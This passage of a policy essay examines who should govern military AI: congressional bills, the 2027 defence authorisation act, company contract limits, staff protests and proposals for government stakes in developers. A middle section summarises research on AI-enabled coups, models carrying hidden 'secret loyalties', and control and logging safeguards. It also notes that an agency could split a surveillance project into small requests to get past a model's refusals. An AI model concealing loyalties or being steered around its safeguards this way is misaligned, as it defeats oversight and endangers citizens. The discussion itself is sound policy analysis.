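| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin, March) | No lethal strike without human authorisation | No use of AI to launch | No use of AI for domestic mass surveillance |
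| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand, 2 June) | Restrictions on fully autonomous weapons; senior approval for some "high-consequence actions" | Restrictions on AI in deployment | Restrictions on domestic use |
| HALO Act (Schiff, 8 June) | A named commander keeps ultimate authority; records of how targets were chosen | Humans stay in decisions to use them | No profiling based only on constitutionally protected activity; no acquiring personal data in breach of federal privacy protections |

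Slotkin's bill comes closest to writing Anthropic's two limits into law. Schiff's surveillance rule is more detailed but could be weaker, because a ban on acquiring data in breach of privacy law adds little where the law lets an agency buy the data. His bill would usefully extend its restrictions to help the department gives other federal agencies, so the military could not do for a civilian agency what it may not do for itself. It would also require a new review whenever a weapon's AI changes significantly, which makes sense because suppliers replace their AI products every few months.

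A law's definitions matter at least as much as its prohibitions. One of the Senate bills published on GovInfo defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This definition, like OpenAI's word "directing", would leave out a model that sorts intelligence and suggests targets to an officer, which is close to how the US military uses AI today. Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said that in the war with Iran, AI tools sift huge amounts of data in seconds while people remain responsible for decisions on force.

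A person who makes the final decision may still have little influence over it. Rostoum notes that the software shapes the options the officer sees, and Toh and Ayoub warn that officers may become too willing to defer to it. A law against autonomous weapons could therefore leave the military's current use of AI almost unchanged.

### The defence authorisation bill for 2027

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, so members who want to change defence policy try to attach their measures to it. Basumallik and colleagues note that Congress has used the act to ban the government from using certain Chinese telecommunications companies and, in the 2026 version, foreign AI products such as DeepSeek. The bill for fiscal 2027 is the first since the Anthropic dispute.

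Breaking Defense reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June and approved it by 18 votes to 9. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the AI text largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted into the committee's draft. The AI text would turn the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and add specific requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down. The system would need a fail-safe that returns it to manual control, and the military would have to keep records of the data and logic behind the choice of targets.

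The Senate text would also write the existing review process into law and add standards for testing. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. The administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds, so it might not have enough staff to do this. The Pentagon would also have to collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

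The committee would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it left out Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons. Liang finds the committee's text on surveillance less specific than the other Democratic proposals. Basumallik and colleagues add that the committee's text doesn't directly address the directive's waivers, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still waive reviews. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, also see important gaps in Congress's proposals to protect civilians.

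The same draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies and would create a new command for robotics and autonomous systems. It would disappoint people who wanted Congress to adopt Anthropic's position. The committee accepted lethal autonomous weapons and tried to regulate them, which shows that giving the decision to Congress doesn't guarantee strict limits.

The House Armed Services Committee wrote a shorter text that leaves more to the Pentagon. It would give the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including procedures to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. More ambitiously, it would have the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning. *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Bryan Clark of the Hudson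 Institute called this a "big change". The extension could cover the models that suggest targets to officers, though the Pentagon would write the rules.

The full House passed its bill on 22 July by a narrow, largely party-line vote. MeriTalk gives the count as 219–206, while *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026) gives it as 216–212. The committee's bill stalled in the Senate on 14 July, when leaders needed 60 votes to move towards a debate and got 50, with 46 against, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

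In mid-November the two chambers still had to negotiate a compromise (Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026), and they were also divided over the size of the defence budget and the war with Iran. Senator Tim Kaine expects the policy bill and the spending bill to "get resolved at the same time" (Defense Daily, *Kaine*), so a fight over money could hold up the rules on AI. At the start of December members were still trying to add limits on chip exports (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

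So none of the AI provisions was law by then, and Congress had not settled which would survive. The ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions probably has a good chance, because members of both parties have sought one since 2023. The Senate's detailed requirements for autonomous weapons are at greater risk, because the House preferred to leave such details to the Pentagon.

On 19 November Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published the outline of a separate bill that deals with the developers themselves, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act. Frontier developers would have to adopt safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more about their work. The government could fine violators and stop a dangerous model in an emergency. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping,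 Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) doesn't mention military use. If the bill became law, it would give the government some control over what companies build, but rules on what the armed forces do with it would still have to come from the defence bill or another statute.

### Speed, expertise and votes

The usual objection to leaving this to Congress is that legislatures are slow and short of technical staff. Critics can point to the defence act for 2026. Congress told the department to develop a standard framework for assessing its AI models, but the framework isn't due until June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Developers will have released many new models by then. The act defines a major system as one with at least 500 users in the department, and Basumallik and colleagues worry that some of the most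 powerful systems may have fewer.

The act also required the department to set up a committee of senior officials by 1 April 2026 to prepare for much more advanced AI, but gave it no dedicated staff or budget. Three months after the deadline, there was no public evidence of whether the committee existed, although the department had no duty to announce it.

Congress can draft quickly. Reed and Coons introduced their bill on 8 June, and the Senate committee added most of it to the defence bill two days later, less than four months after the break with Anthropic. The delay came afterwards, when the Senate couldn't agree to debate the bill, a problem that more engineers on the staff wouldn't have solved.

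Careful drafting can make Congress's lack of expertise less of a problem. A statute can set out who must approve a weapon and which records the department must keep, and leave the technical standards to specialists. But the more Congress leaves open, the more discretion it returns to the officials it was trying to limit. The 2026 act directs the department to create "governance structures" for AI without defining them. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could write stricter rules if it made them expire after a year or two, so that it had to revisit them. This would keep the rules current, but a deadlocked Congress might let them lapse.

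House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress's response. According to Lau and colleagues, the caucus will draw on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. These contacts can answer questions quickly, but many will work for the companies and agencies that Congress is trying to supervise.

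Congress has ways to make officials comply. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes that the Senate's version of the bill restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. This penalty falls on the people responsible and doesn't deprive soldiers of equipment, even if it sounds petty.

Congress can rarely limit a president without help from members of his own party. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, but they will still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end debate on most bills, and two thirds of both chambers to override a veto. This dependence on the president's party is probably a worse weakness than slowness, because a president who benefits from a gap in the law needs only a little over a third of one chamber to keep it open.

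Supporters of the legislative view haven't said what would prove them wrong either. The next two defence bills would be a fair test. Many of the incoming Democratic chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the Pentagon. If the bills still include no binding limit on surveillance or autonomous weapons, leaving the matter to Congress will look much the same in practice as leaving it to the president. It would also count against the legislative view if a statutory limit kept commanders from using a system they badly needed and Congress took years to correct it.

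## The case for limits held outside the government

Presidential and congressional command both rely on people inside the state to refuse or report unlawful orders. Some researchers expect AI to replace many of those people. If it does, tighter government control of AI could endanger democracy. Some people therefore want companies, courts, employees and independent bodies to share control of AI with the government.

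### How AI could make a coup easier

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar set out the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. A later essay, Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, applies it to armies, intelligence agencies and the police. In outline:

1. Seizing power has always needed the cooperation of many people. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the state running, so enough refusals can stop a coup.
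2. AI systems will be able to do much of this work instead.
3. A system that perfectly obeys its user won't refuse an order because the order is unlawful.
4. A handful of people in charge of such systems could therefore take power without winning over anyone else.

Forethought supports the first premise with the example of South Korea in 2024, where several commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. The legislature also acted as a check, voting within hours to end martial law, and soldiers have obeyed orders in many other coups. But the premise depends only on the weaker claim that a plotter must win people over and sometimes fails.

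The second premise is a forecast. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that the US military struck more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran, using AI to summarise intelligence, rank targets and assemble strike plans. It predicts that AI agents will spread next to logistics, maintenance and cyber operations. These uses would not let a general seize a capital on his own, but a leader who wants to watch and prosecute his opponents mostly needs analysts, and AI is much closer to replacing analysts than infantry. The gradual erosion that Forethought also describes, in which cheap data processing makes political prosecutions easier, therefore looks nearer than a coup.

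The third premise separates this danger from the more familiar one of misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers didn't intend. Solving misalignment would not reduce this danger and might increase it, because a plotter could then rely on his machines. The premise assumes that nobody has trained the system to refuse such orders, and several of the proposed safeguards try to change that.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three routes to a coup. A leader could have AI staff built to be openly loyal to him. Someone could hide a secret loyalty in a model that others then deploy. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself. A company's executives could take the last two routes as easily as a president could, so this is an argument against anyone having sole control, and it gives no reason to trust Anthropic's chief executive over the defense secretary. Forethought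 accepts that AI may also remove human checks inside companies, but treats government as a special case because of its size and its monopoly on legitimate force.

### Safeguards for government AI

The main safeguards that Forethought proposes would work as follows:

| Safeguard | How it would work | Who would hold the check |
|---|---|---|
| Law-following AI | The developer trains the model to refuse unlawful orders, even from an authorised user | The developer, under rules that the legislature sets |
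| Shared authorisation | An autonomous weapon operates only after several people approve, and no one person may command more than a set amount of force | The other people whose approval it needs |
| Geofencing | Software stops a weapon from operating in certain places, such as the country's own cities | Whoever controls the software |
| Logging | Agencies record their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records | Auditors and courts, after the event |
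| Automated flagging | Software reports suspicious AI behaviour to an outside body | A special court or a congressional committee |
| Audits | The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, gets more capacity to examine military and intelligence AI | Congress |
| Whistleblower reform | National security staff can take their concerns to Congress | Congress |

Secret loyalties need a different kind of inspection, because a model with one would behave normally until something triggered it. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes four defences: securing the computers, auditing the training data, testing the finished model, and "AI control", which means limiting the damage a model could do if it were disloyal. It also recommends that the government run exercises in which experts try to compromise its systems.

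Law-following AI is the most ambitious idea in the table and probably the hardest to build. Forethought admits that nobody has settled which laws a model should follow or how likely a violation must be before it refuses. A model that used the executive's reading of the law would rarely refuse anything important, while applying its own reading would give the developer who trained it some of the power of a judge. Even a minimal rule against helping to overthrow the constitution is hard to apply, since an order to shut down a city's phone network looks much the same in a coup as in the response to a terrorist attack. A supplier would also want statutory protection, because the D.C. Circuit has treated training a model to refuse tasks as a form of manipulation.

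Logging is more practical because AI systems produce written records as they work, which makes them easier to audit than people, and other software can search those records quickly. Contracts often forbid suppliers to keep any data, but an agency could still keep its own logs. Officials planning an abuse might switch the logging off, so an outside body would have to treat a gap in the records as a warning and have the power to demand an explanation.

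In *When the Guardrails Come Off*, Ryan (2026) wants independent technical bodies with security clearances to check whether the limits in AI contracts work in classified systems. This would address his complaint that the public has no independent way to tell whether OpenAI's limits are "functioning or merely stated". But the executive generally decides who gets a clearance, so it could leave such a body without staff by refusing clearances.

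Most of these measures also need an act of Congress. They would make congressional control more effective, but they can't replace it while Congress is deadlocked. A company can write limits into its contracts without waiting for Congress.

### Why a company might set limits

Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs' guardrails from government overreach* (2026) argues that Anthropic's two limits are essential because the law and existing oversight do too little to prevent abuse. The group filed a court brief for dozens of scientists at OpenAI and Google, who signed in a personal capacity. The scientists wrote that today's best systems cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting. They argued that "in the absence of public law", developers' contractual and technical requirements are "a vital safeguard", as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.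 They accepted that such limits could be established in other ways, so their case for company limits would weaken considerably once Congress acted.

Anthropic's two limits, on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, rest on different grounds. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" to national defence but that today's models aren't reliable enough for them. He offered to work with the department on making them more reliable, and says it did not accept. His objection to these weapons is close to an engineer refusing to certify a product for a use it can't handle, which suppliers do routinely. His objection to mass surveillance is more political, because he is asking the department to observe a limit that Congress has not imposed.

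Hours before Amodei published his statement, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote on X that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", as quoted by Common Dreams. He and Amodei probably meant different things by "mass surveillance". Amodei includes combining records that agencies can buy without a warrant. If Parnell meant only what the law already forbids, his assurance doesn't cover the practice that worries Amodei most.

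### Unelected and free to change their minds

Gantt (2026) makes the fullest case against company limits in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*. He thinks both limits are sensible but objects that nobody elected the people who set them. He calls the practice of private firms regulating their government customers "reverse regulation". A new chief executive or board could quietly revise the terms, and voters would have no recourse.

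Palmer Luckey, the Anduril founder, adds that even a harmless-sounding contract term involves policy decisions. As Wiblin (2026) summarises his argument, a ban on targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting, and the supplier would get a say in both. The same is true of Anthropic's terms, since someone has to decide when surveillance becomes "mass".

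Wiblin, a podcast host who has long called for more government oversight of AI, replies that Luckey confuses governing with declining to help. He argues that a citizen who refuses work he thinks immoral hasn't taken over the state, and that undemocratic countries are the ones that demand a right to compel him. He adds that, under its contract, Anthropic could not have cut the military off suddenly. He also thinks a far-sighted defense secretary might welcome the limits as a restraint on a less scrupulous successor.

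He cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies restricting military use as to say the military should use the tools however it wants. The poll is good evidence against the claim that company limits go against public opinion, but it doesn't show that people want companies rather than Congress to write the rules.

In his reply, Wiblin defends Anthropic's right to refuse, but his defense doesn't make the limits durable. Gantt points out that Anthropic weakened its safety policy in 2026. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in 2025. But Anthropic has kept its two military limits despite a presidential ban and the loss of the Pentagon's business.

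Investors may now test the limits that companies set. Gantt thinks a company with public shareholders will find a costly limit hard to keep, although trusts or founders' votes on company boards might slow a change. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, see a financial reason to keep one. They note that users prefer the best model to a lower-ranked one only about six times in ten, so a reputation for morality helps a developer stand out. They call Amodei's stance "primarily posturing" and think it may well have been worth the lost contracts. A limit protects people whatever the company's motive, but if either account is right, it will probably last only as long as the company can afford it.

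Contractual limits are also hard to enforce. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude, and Gantt expects courts to be very reluctant to stop a president from using AI in a military operation, even in breach of contract. A refusal trained into the model avoids this problem because no one has to monitor how the model is used. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic put its limits both in its contracts and in safeguards built into Claude. Still, an agency could divide a surveillance project into small requests that each look like ordinary data analysis, and the model might help with all of them.

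Gantt worries most that private limits weaken the demand for public ones. If the department had accepted Anthropic's terms, he argues, nobody would have protested and no legislator would have held a hearing. The history partly supports him. The department had used Claude Gov under both limits since March 2025, and the main bills to restrict military AI appeared only after the arrangement broke down in public in early 2026. But Congress has also been slow to regulate AI where no company limit existed, so complacency can't fully explain the delay.

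### When the state can buy from someone else

When a supplier refuses, the state can still buy from others, which is the best answer to the charge that Anthropic was governing. Sanders and Schneier write that the leading models are nearly interchangeable and that the Pentagon has already deployed dozens of models with published weights. They conclude that losing Anthropic did the Pentagon little harm. The Pentagon's agreements with Anthropic's main American rivals suggest that they were largely right.

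The same fact makes the limit much less useful as a safeguard. If the department can use Gemini or ChatGPT for the same work, Anthropic's refusal protects nobody from surveillance. The refusal may cause some delay, and it makes the government say publicly what it wants to be free to do, which has some value because most military use of AI is secret. The more a company's refusal prevents, the more it resembles the veto that Luckey complains about.

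The argument that the government can switch suppliers fails when there is only one, as was the case when Claude was the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified network. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* notes that the state remains legally accountable for military action even when it relies on companies for models and computing, so if the only supplier refused a task, officials would have to answer to voters for something they couldn't carry out.

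Several suppliers could produce the same result by refusing together. Fortune (2026) reports that nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their companies to adopt both of Anthropic's limits. If the companies had agreed, the department could still have used models with published weights, which no developer can withdraw. Those models may be less capable, but they are probably good enough to sort through purchased records. A joint refusal would therefore be more effective against uses that need the best models. It would also be much harder to defend as an ordinary commercial choice.

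### Employees and whistleblowers

Employees have sometimes changed what their companies sell to armies. In 2018 four thousand Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, and Google did not renew the contract, as Creative Collaboration's *Google DeepMind workers vote to unionise after classified Pentagon AI deal* (2026) recounts. Forethought hopes to build on this kind of influence with a coalition of AI researchers who would pledge not to work on certain uses. Each researcher would pledge individually, partly to avoid antitrust trouble. The coalition's model is the Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the wartime atomic bomb project founded in 1945. The federation supported the 1946 law that put atomic energy under civilian control.

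In 2025, Microsoft fired several employees who protested against its work for the Israeli military. That September, it cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit after The Guardian and its partners reported that the unit kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The protests had kept up pressure on Microsoft, but it acted because of the evidence journalists found.

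Employees had less success in 2026. More than 600 at Google urged the company not to sign a classified deal with the Pentagon, according to Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). Google signed on 27 April. Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026) reports that the terms allow "any lawful purpose".

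A week later, staff at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, asked the company to recognise two unions to represent more than 1,000 people. They want Google to end military use of its AI, restore the weapons pledge and create an independent ethics body. Gadget Review's *Google DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Over Military AI Contracts* (2026) makes clear that the 98% vote in favour was among members of the Communication Workers Union, not all staff, as headlines said. Even if the unions win compulsory recognition, British law would oblige Google to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, so it could refuse to discuss its customers.

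Skilled AI researchers are expensive and hard to replace, so a large group of them could probably still stop a project by leaving, though one person seldom can. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics operations teams at OpenAI, resigned in March over its Pentagon agreement, but the agreement went ahead. She supported a role for AI in national security but objected that OpenAI had announced the deal "without the guardrails defined", as quoted in The Nightly's *OpenAI hardware chief Caitlin Kalinowski resigns over Pentagon AI deal*. The coup argument also applies to the companies' own staff, because a developer that can automate its research has less to fear from a walkout.

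Whistleblowing, by contrast, may need only one person with the right information. But a developer's staff know about the model and seldom about its classified uses, as Google's employees told their chief executive. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, protects some developers' employees who report catastrophic risks, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The people who know how an agency uses AI are mostly officers, analysts and cleared contractors, and they risk prosecution if they tell the public. Forethought therefore strongly emphasizes letting them speak to Congress.

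Better protection for whistleblowers would help most when an agency breaks the law, and less when its lawyers have approved the use, because whistleblower laws mainly cover illegality, serious mismanagement and danger to the public. An analyst who saw colleagues use AI to build profiles of Americans from purchased records might have nothing illegal to report. A right to tell Congress about lawful but troubling uses would cover such cases, but it would help only if the committee receiving the report wanted to act on it.

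## The case for public ownership of the companies

Usage policies, pledges and staff protests all leave a developer's shareholders and directors in charge of it. Public ownership would make the state one of those shareholders, or the only one. Senator Bernie Sanders, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and President Trump all spoke in favour of some version of this in 2026, but they had very different things in mind. A stake of a few per cent would mostly bring in money. Half of the shares would bring votes as well, while full nationalisation would turn the company into part of the state. The sums also differ greatly, as a comparison based on OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, reported in Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), makes clear:

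| | Altman's idea | Sanders's bill | Full nationalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of each company | 5% | 50% | 100% |
| How the state gets it | Companies donate it | A tax that companies pay in new shares | Compulsory purchase |
| Who holds it | A public fund | A Treasury trust fund under a seven-member commission | The executive, unless Congress decides otherwise |
| Votes | Apparently undecided | Half | All |
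| Value at OpenAI | $62.5 billion | $625 billion | $1.25 trillion |

### A few per cent for revenue

In April OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", as quoted in Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026). Altman had been pressing the idea on the Trump administration over the past year, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026), and people in the industry were discussing stakes of 1% to 5%. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, cites a July Financial Times report that Altman wanted each leading AI company to contribute 5% of its equity.

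Five per cent of OpenAI is worth only about $180 for each American, and the government could distribute that money only by selling the shares. If it kept them, it would receive dividends, which loss-making companies seldom pay. Fortune (2026) called a stake in companies that burn tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer". That description fits a purchase better than a gift, since donated shares would cost taxpayers nothing. But a purchase seems unlikely. The Trump administration had announced 43 equity deals by late October, worth about $30 billion in total, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. That is roughly half the price of 5% of OpenAI.

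On 5 June Trump said the government might take stakes in AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* cites a report that his officials disagreed about where to put the shares. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted them in "Trump Accounts", investment accounts for American children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Neither preference determines who would vote the shares. Trump still sounded undecided in the autumn. When TIME asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he replied "I might. Maybe I could do that", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

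Neither company appears to have agreed to anything since. A source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Both companies have raised money elsewhere. Anthropic raised $93.5 billion in November by listing on the stock market, according to CNA's *Anthropic founder to make large gift to Trump accounts, Bessent says*. The gift would share some of one founder's wealth without giving the public any say in the company. OpenAI postponed its listing and raised $11 billion privately in a round that includes investors from the United Arab Emirates. The Saudi company Humain already has a significant minority stake in xAI. Gulf investors therefore own stakes in American frontier developers, while the US government seems to own none.

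### Half the shares for control

Sanders wants control as well as money. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, released on 18 June, would impose a tax, payable in shares, on any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. The company would issue the government one new share for every existing share, which would give the government half of the company. This would apply to each class of share, so if founders or a trust hold shares with extra votes, the government would get an equal number of those too. A company that underpaid would owe a penalty that raises the government's stake to 60%.

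A trust fund in the Treasury would hold the shares, and a new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote them. The president would choose its seven members from lists that the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House draw up, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The members would put as many directors on each company's board as the shares allow, and would have to publish their votes at least every quarter. The directors could put worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and the company's solvency ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it.

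Half of the votes would let the commission block any proposal that needs a majority. That would usually be enough to pass proposals as well, because some other shareholders will not vote and others will agree with the commission.

Sanders expects the fund to be worth nearly $7 trillion and to pay every American more than $1,000 a year. At the most recent valuations before Anthropic's listing, half of OpenAI and Anthropic together was worth only about $1.1 trillion. Much of the rest would have to come from chipmakers and cloud companies, which Sanders's bill also covers. The payments are harder to explain, because five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion a year, and dividends on that scale look unlikely even with profitable chipmakers such as Nvidia in the fund. The fund could raise the cash by selling shares, but it would lose votes with each sale. Under the bill, no payout may require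 a sale, but the only sources of cash it names are the shares and the income they earn.

The tax would also make it expensive for a developer to raise money, because whenever it sold a share to an investor it would have to issue another to the fund for nothing. Suppose the fund owns half of a company worth $100 billion, and the company raises $10 billion at a fair price. The company is now worth $110 billion. The fund's half is worth $55 billion and the new investor's stake is worth $10 billion, which leaves the earlier private shareholders with $45 billion, down from $50 billion, so they have in effect paid the fund $5 billion. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, so this would be a heavy cost, although people who want AI development to slow down might count it as a benefit.

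Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) objects that the bill would create a new regulatory regime as well as a tax. Companies would have 90 days to separate their AI business from everything else they do, so SpaceX would have to give up either its rockets or its AI models. TAG24 gives the bill virtually no chance of passing. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in January, and Trump could veto it if the new Democratic majorities revived it.

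### Full nationalisation

Trump flatly rejected nationalising the leading developers when TIME asked him about it, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*. In the same interview, he called the Justice Department his "guardrail" against companies that "do bad things", as quoted in Anews' *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks* (2026). But Palantir CEO Alex Karp warned other executives in June that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" frontier developers, Fortune reported.

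The argument for full public ownership is that the government would no longer have to bargain with the companies. It would hold the model weights, so no supplier could refuse a use or withdraw a model. It could also decide whether to train the next model, which it can't do as a customer. Full ownership would largely resolve Palmer Luckey's worry about corporate control of foreign policy, at least for AI.

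Buying the companies would be very expensive. The US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property, and OpenAI alone is worth more than the $1.15 trillion defence bill that the House passed in July. Sanders's plan would presumably face lawsuits on the same ground, since shareholders would argue that what he calls a tax is a taking. The government also couldn't force the researchers to stay, and it would still be renting most of the computers.

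The concentration of power in the executive is more worrying than the cost. After nationalisation, the developer that trains the model and the ministry that uses it would answer to the same president, and nobody outside the executive could refuse him. A president who wanted the loyal AI staff that Forethought warns about would control the company that builds them. Congress could restrain a state-owned developer by statute, but it has not yet managed to pass limits on the AI that the executive buys, so it seems optimistic to expect better limits on AI that the executive owns.

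### What the government's existing stakes have bought

The government already owns parts of many companies, though the published examples include no frontier developer. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, counts stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The largest is in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government agreed to invest $8.9 billion for 9.9% of Intel's common stock, without a board seat.

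The government's Intel stake has done very well as an investment. Mint reports that it was worth $61 billion at its peak and about $41 billion in late October. But the government has largely given up the power to overrule Intel's board. Common stock normally carries votes, and Intel announced at the time of the deal that the government would vote with the board on most matters.

Trump had more effect on Intel before the government owned any of it. He publicly called for its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign, and within days Tan had agreed to his suggestion that the government take a 10% stake. CBS News also reports that the White House was instrumental in returning Jensen Huang to his post as chief executive of Nvidia, in which the government apparently held no shares. A president can influence a company's leadership without government ownership, and in ways that are harder for voters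 to follow than a recorded shareholder vote.

MP Materials, which produces rare-earth magnets, said in 2025 that the Defense Department would buy $400 million of its convertible preferred stock and receive a ten-year warrant, which is a right to buy shares later. Holders of preferred stock are paid before ordinary shareholders, but they usually have few votes until they convert it into common stock. The department's influence as a shareholder therefore depends mostly on converting the stock or using the warrant, and it may have more influence as a customer and lender. Many of the administration's deals include loans and supply agreements. The clearest formal power in the portfolio comes from a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets the government veto some of the company's decisions regardless of the size of its stake.

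Tad DeHaven, a Cato analyst, told CBS News that the administration had built its portfolio of company stakes "without legislation", whereas Congress had authorised the bank rescues of 2008. Mint reports that analysts consider the legal authority for many of the deals untested, and that nobody manages the portfolio as a whole. If Trump took 5% of OpenAI in the same way, Congress might have no say in the price, how the shares were voted or how the money was used. Some Democrats have already asked for documents about the stakes, and DeHaven expects the new Congress to investigate them.

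### What supporters hope to gain

Sanders argues that the public deserves a share of the returns because AI models get their value from books, art, code and conversations that the public produced. His bill cites the Alaska Permanent Fund, which began with the state's oil revenue and paid residents $1,000 each in 2025. The fund is a good precedent for sharing money, but receiving a dividend does not give Alaskans a vote on where oil companies drill.

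The argument about control is stronger. Directors appointed by a public commission could prevent what Gantt feared, a new chief executive quietly dropping the company's limits. They could also try to block the training of a model they thought too dangerous, which outsiders can rarely do. A shareholder with half the votes would not have to rely on the managers' goodwill or wait for Congress to pass a law each time the technology changed.

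The commission might not use this power to restrain the military. The five goals in Sanders's bill don't mention surveillance or weapons, and only one commissioner would represent public safety or national security. Directors without a security clearance couldn't read classified contracts, and the commission's annual reports would have to leave out whatever the law keeps secret. Commissioners might have backed Anthropic's two limits to protect public safety, or dropped them to keep the Pentagon's business.

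### When the regulator owns shares

DeHaven compares the government to a referee who has "a personal stake in the teams". This conflict of interest gets worse as the stake grows. A safety rule that cut OpenAI's value by a fifth would cost a 5% shareholder $12.5 billion and a 50% shareholder $125 billion. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that even a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a financial incentive to help the company grow.

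This objection is a little overstated for small stakes. The federal government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, a bigger claim on a profitable developer's earnings than 5% of its shares, and it still regulates the companies it taxes. But tax applies to every company, whereas a shareholder has a reason to favour the companies it partly owns. Altman's plan would avoid this problem if all the leading developers gave the same percentage. In June, however, Tech Times described Anthropic as "sitting it out". If Anthropic stayed out, the government would own part of its rivals while deciding whether to exclude it from defence work.

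The American Action Forum, a think tank, warns that Sanders's plan for the public to own half of every company would put representatives with a common agenda on the boards of competing firms. US competition law forbids one person to be a director of two competitors, and the group thinks separate directors with identical goals could have much the same effect. The bill tries to prevent this by forbidding the commission to coordinate the companies' competitive conduct, but that rule could also block safety measures. If the commissioners thought every developer should delay a dangerous kind of model, voting for the delay at each company would arguably break the rule, even though a common owner is unusually well placed to arrange a joint delay that no developer wants to begin alone.

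The danger that a president would use shares against his critics looks more serious after the events of 2026. In June Trump told Axios (2026) that he had recently come to see Anthropic as a national security threat, though he signalled that relations had since improved. By then the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on the company, in addition to the Pentagon's designation. Anthropic could challenge the designation in court. If Trump had controlled half of its votes, he could have tried to replace the directors instead. Anthropic would probably have found a First Amendment claim harder to prove in that case, because shareholders routinely change a company's leaders without having to justify it.

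Sanders's commission would give the president less direct control over the votes, provided that courts enforce the limits on removing its members. Altman's 5% stake is too small to replace anyone, which is a point in its favour, but its size also makes it nearly useless for controlling the company.

### Which part of the state holds the shares

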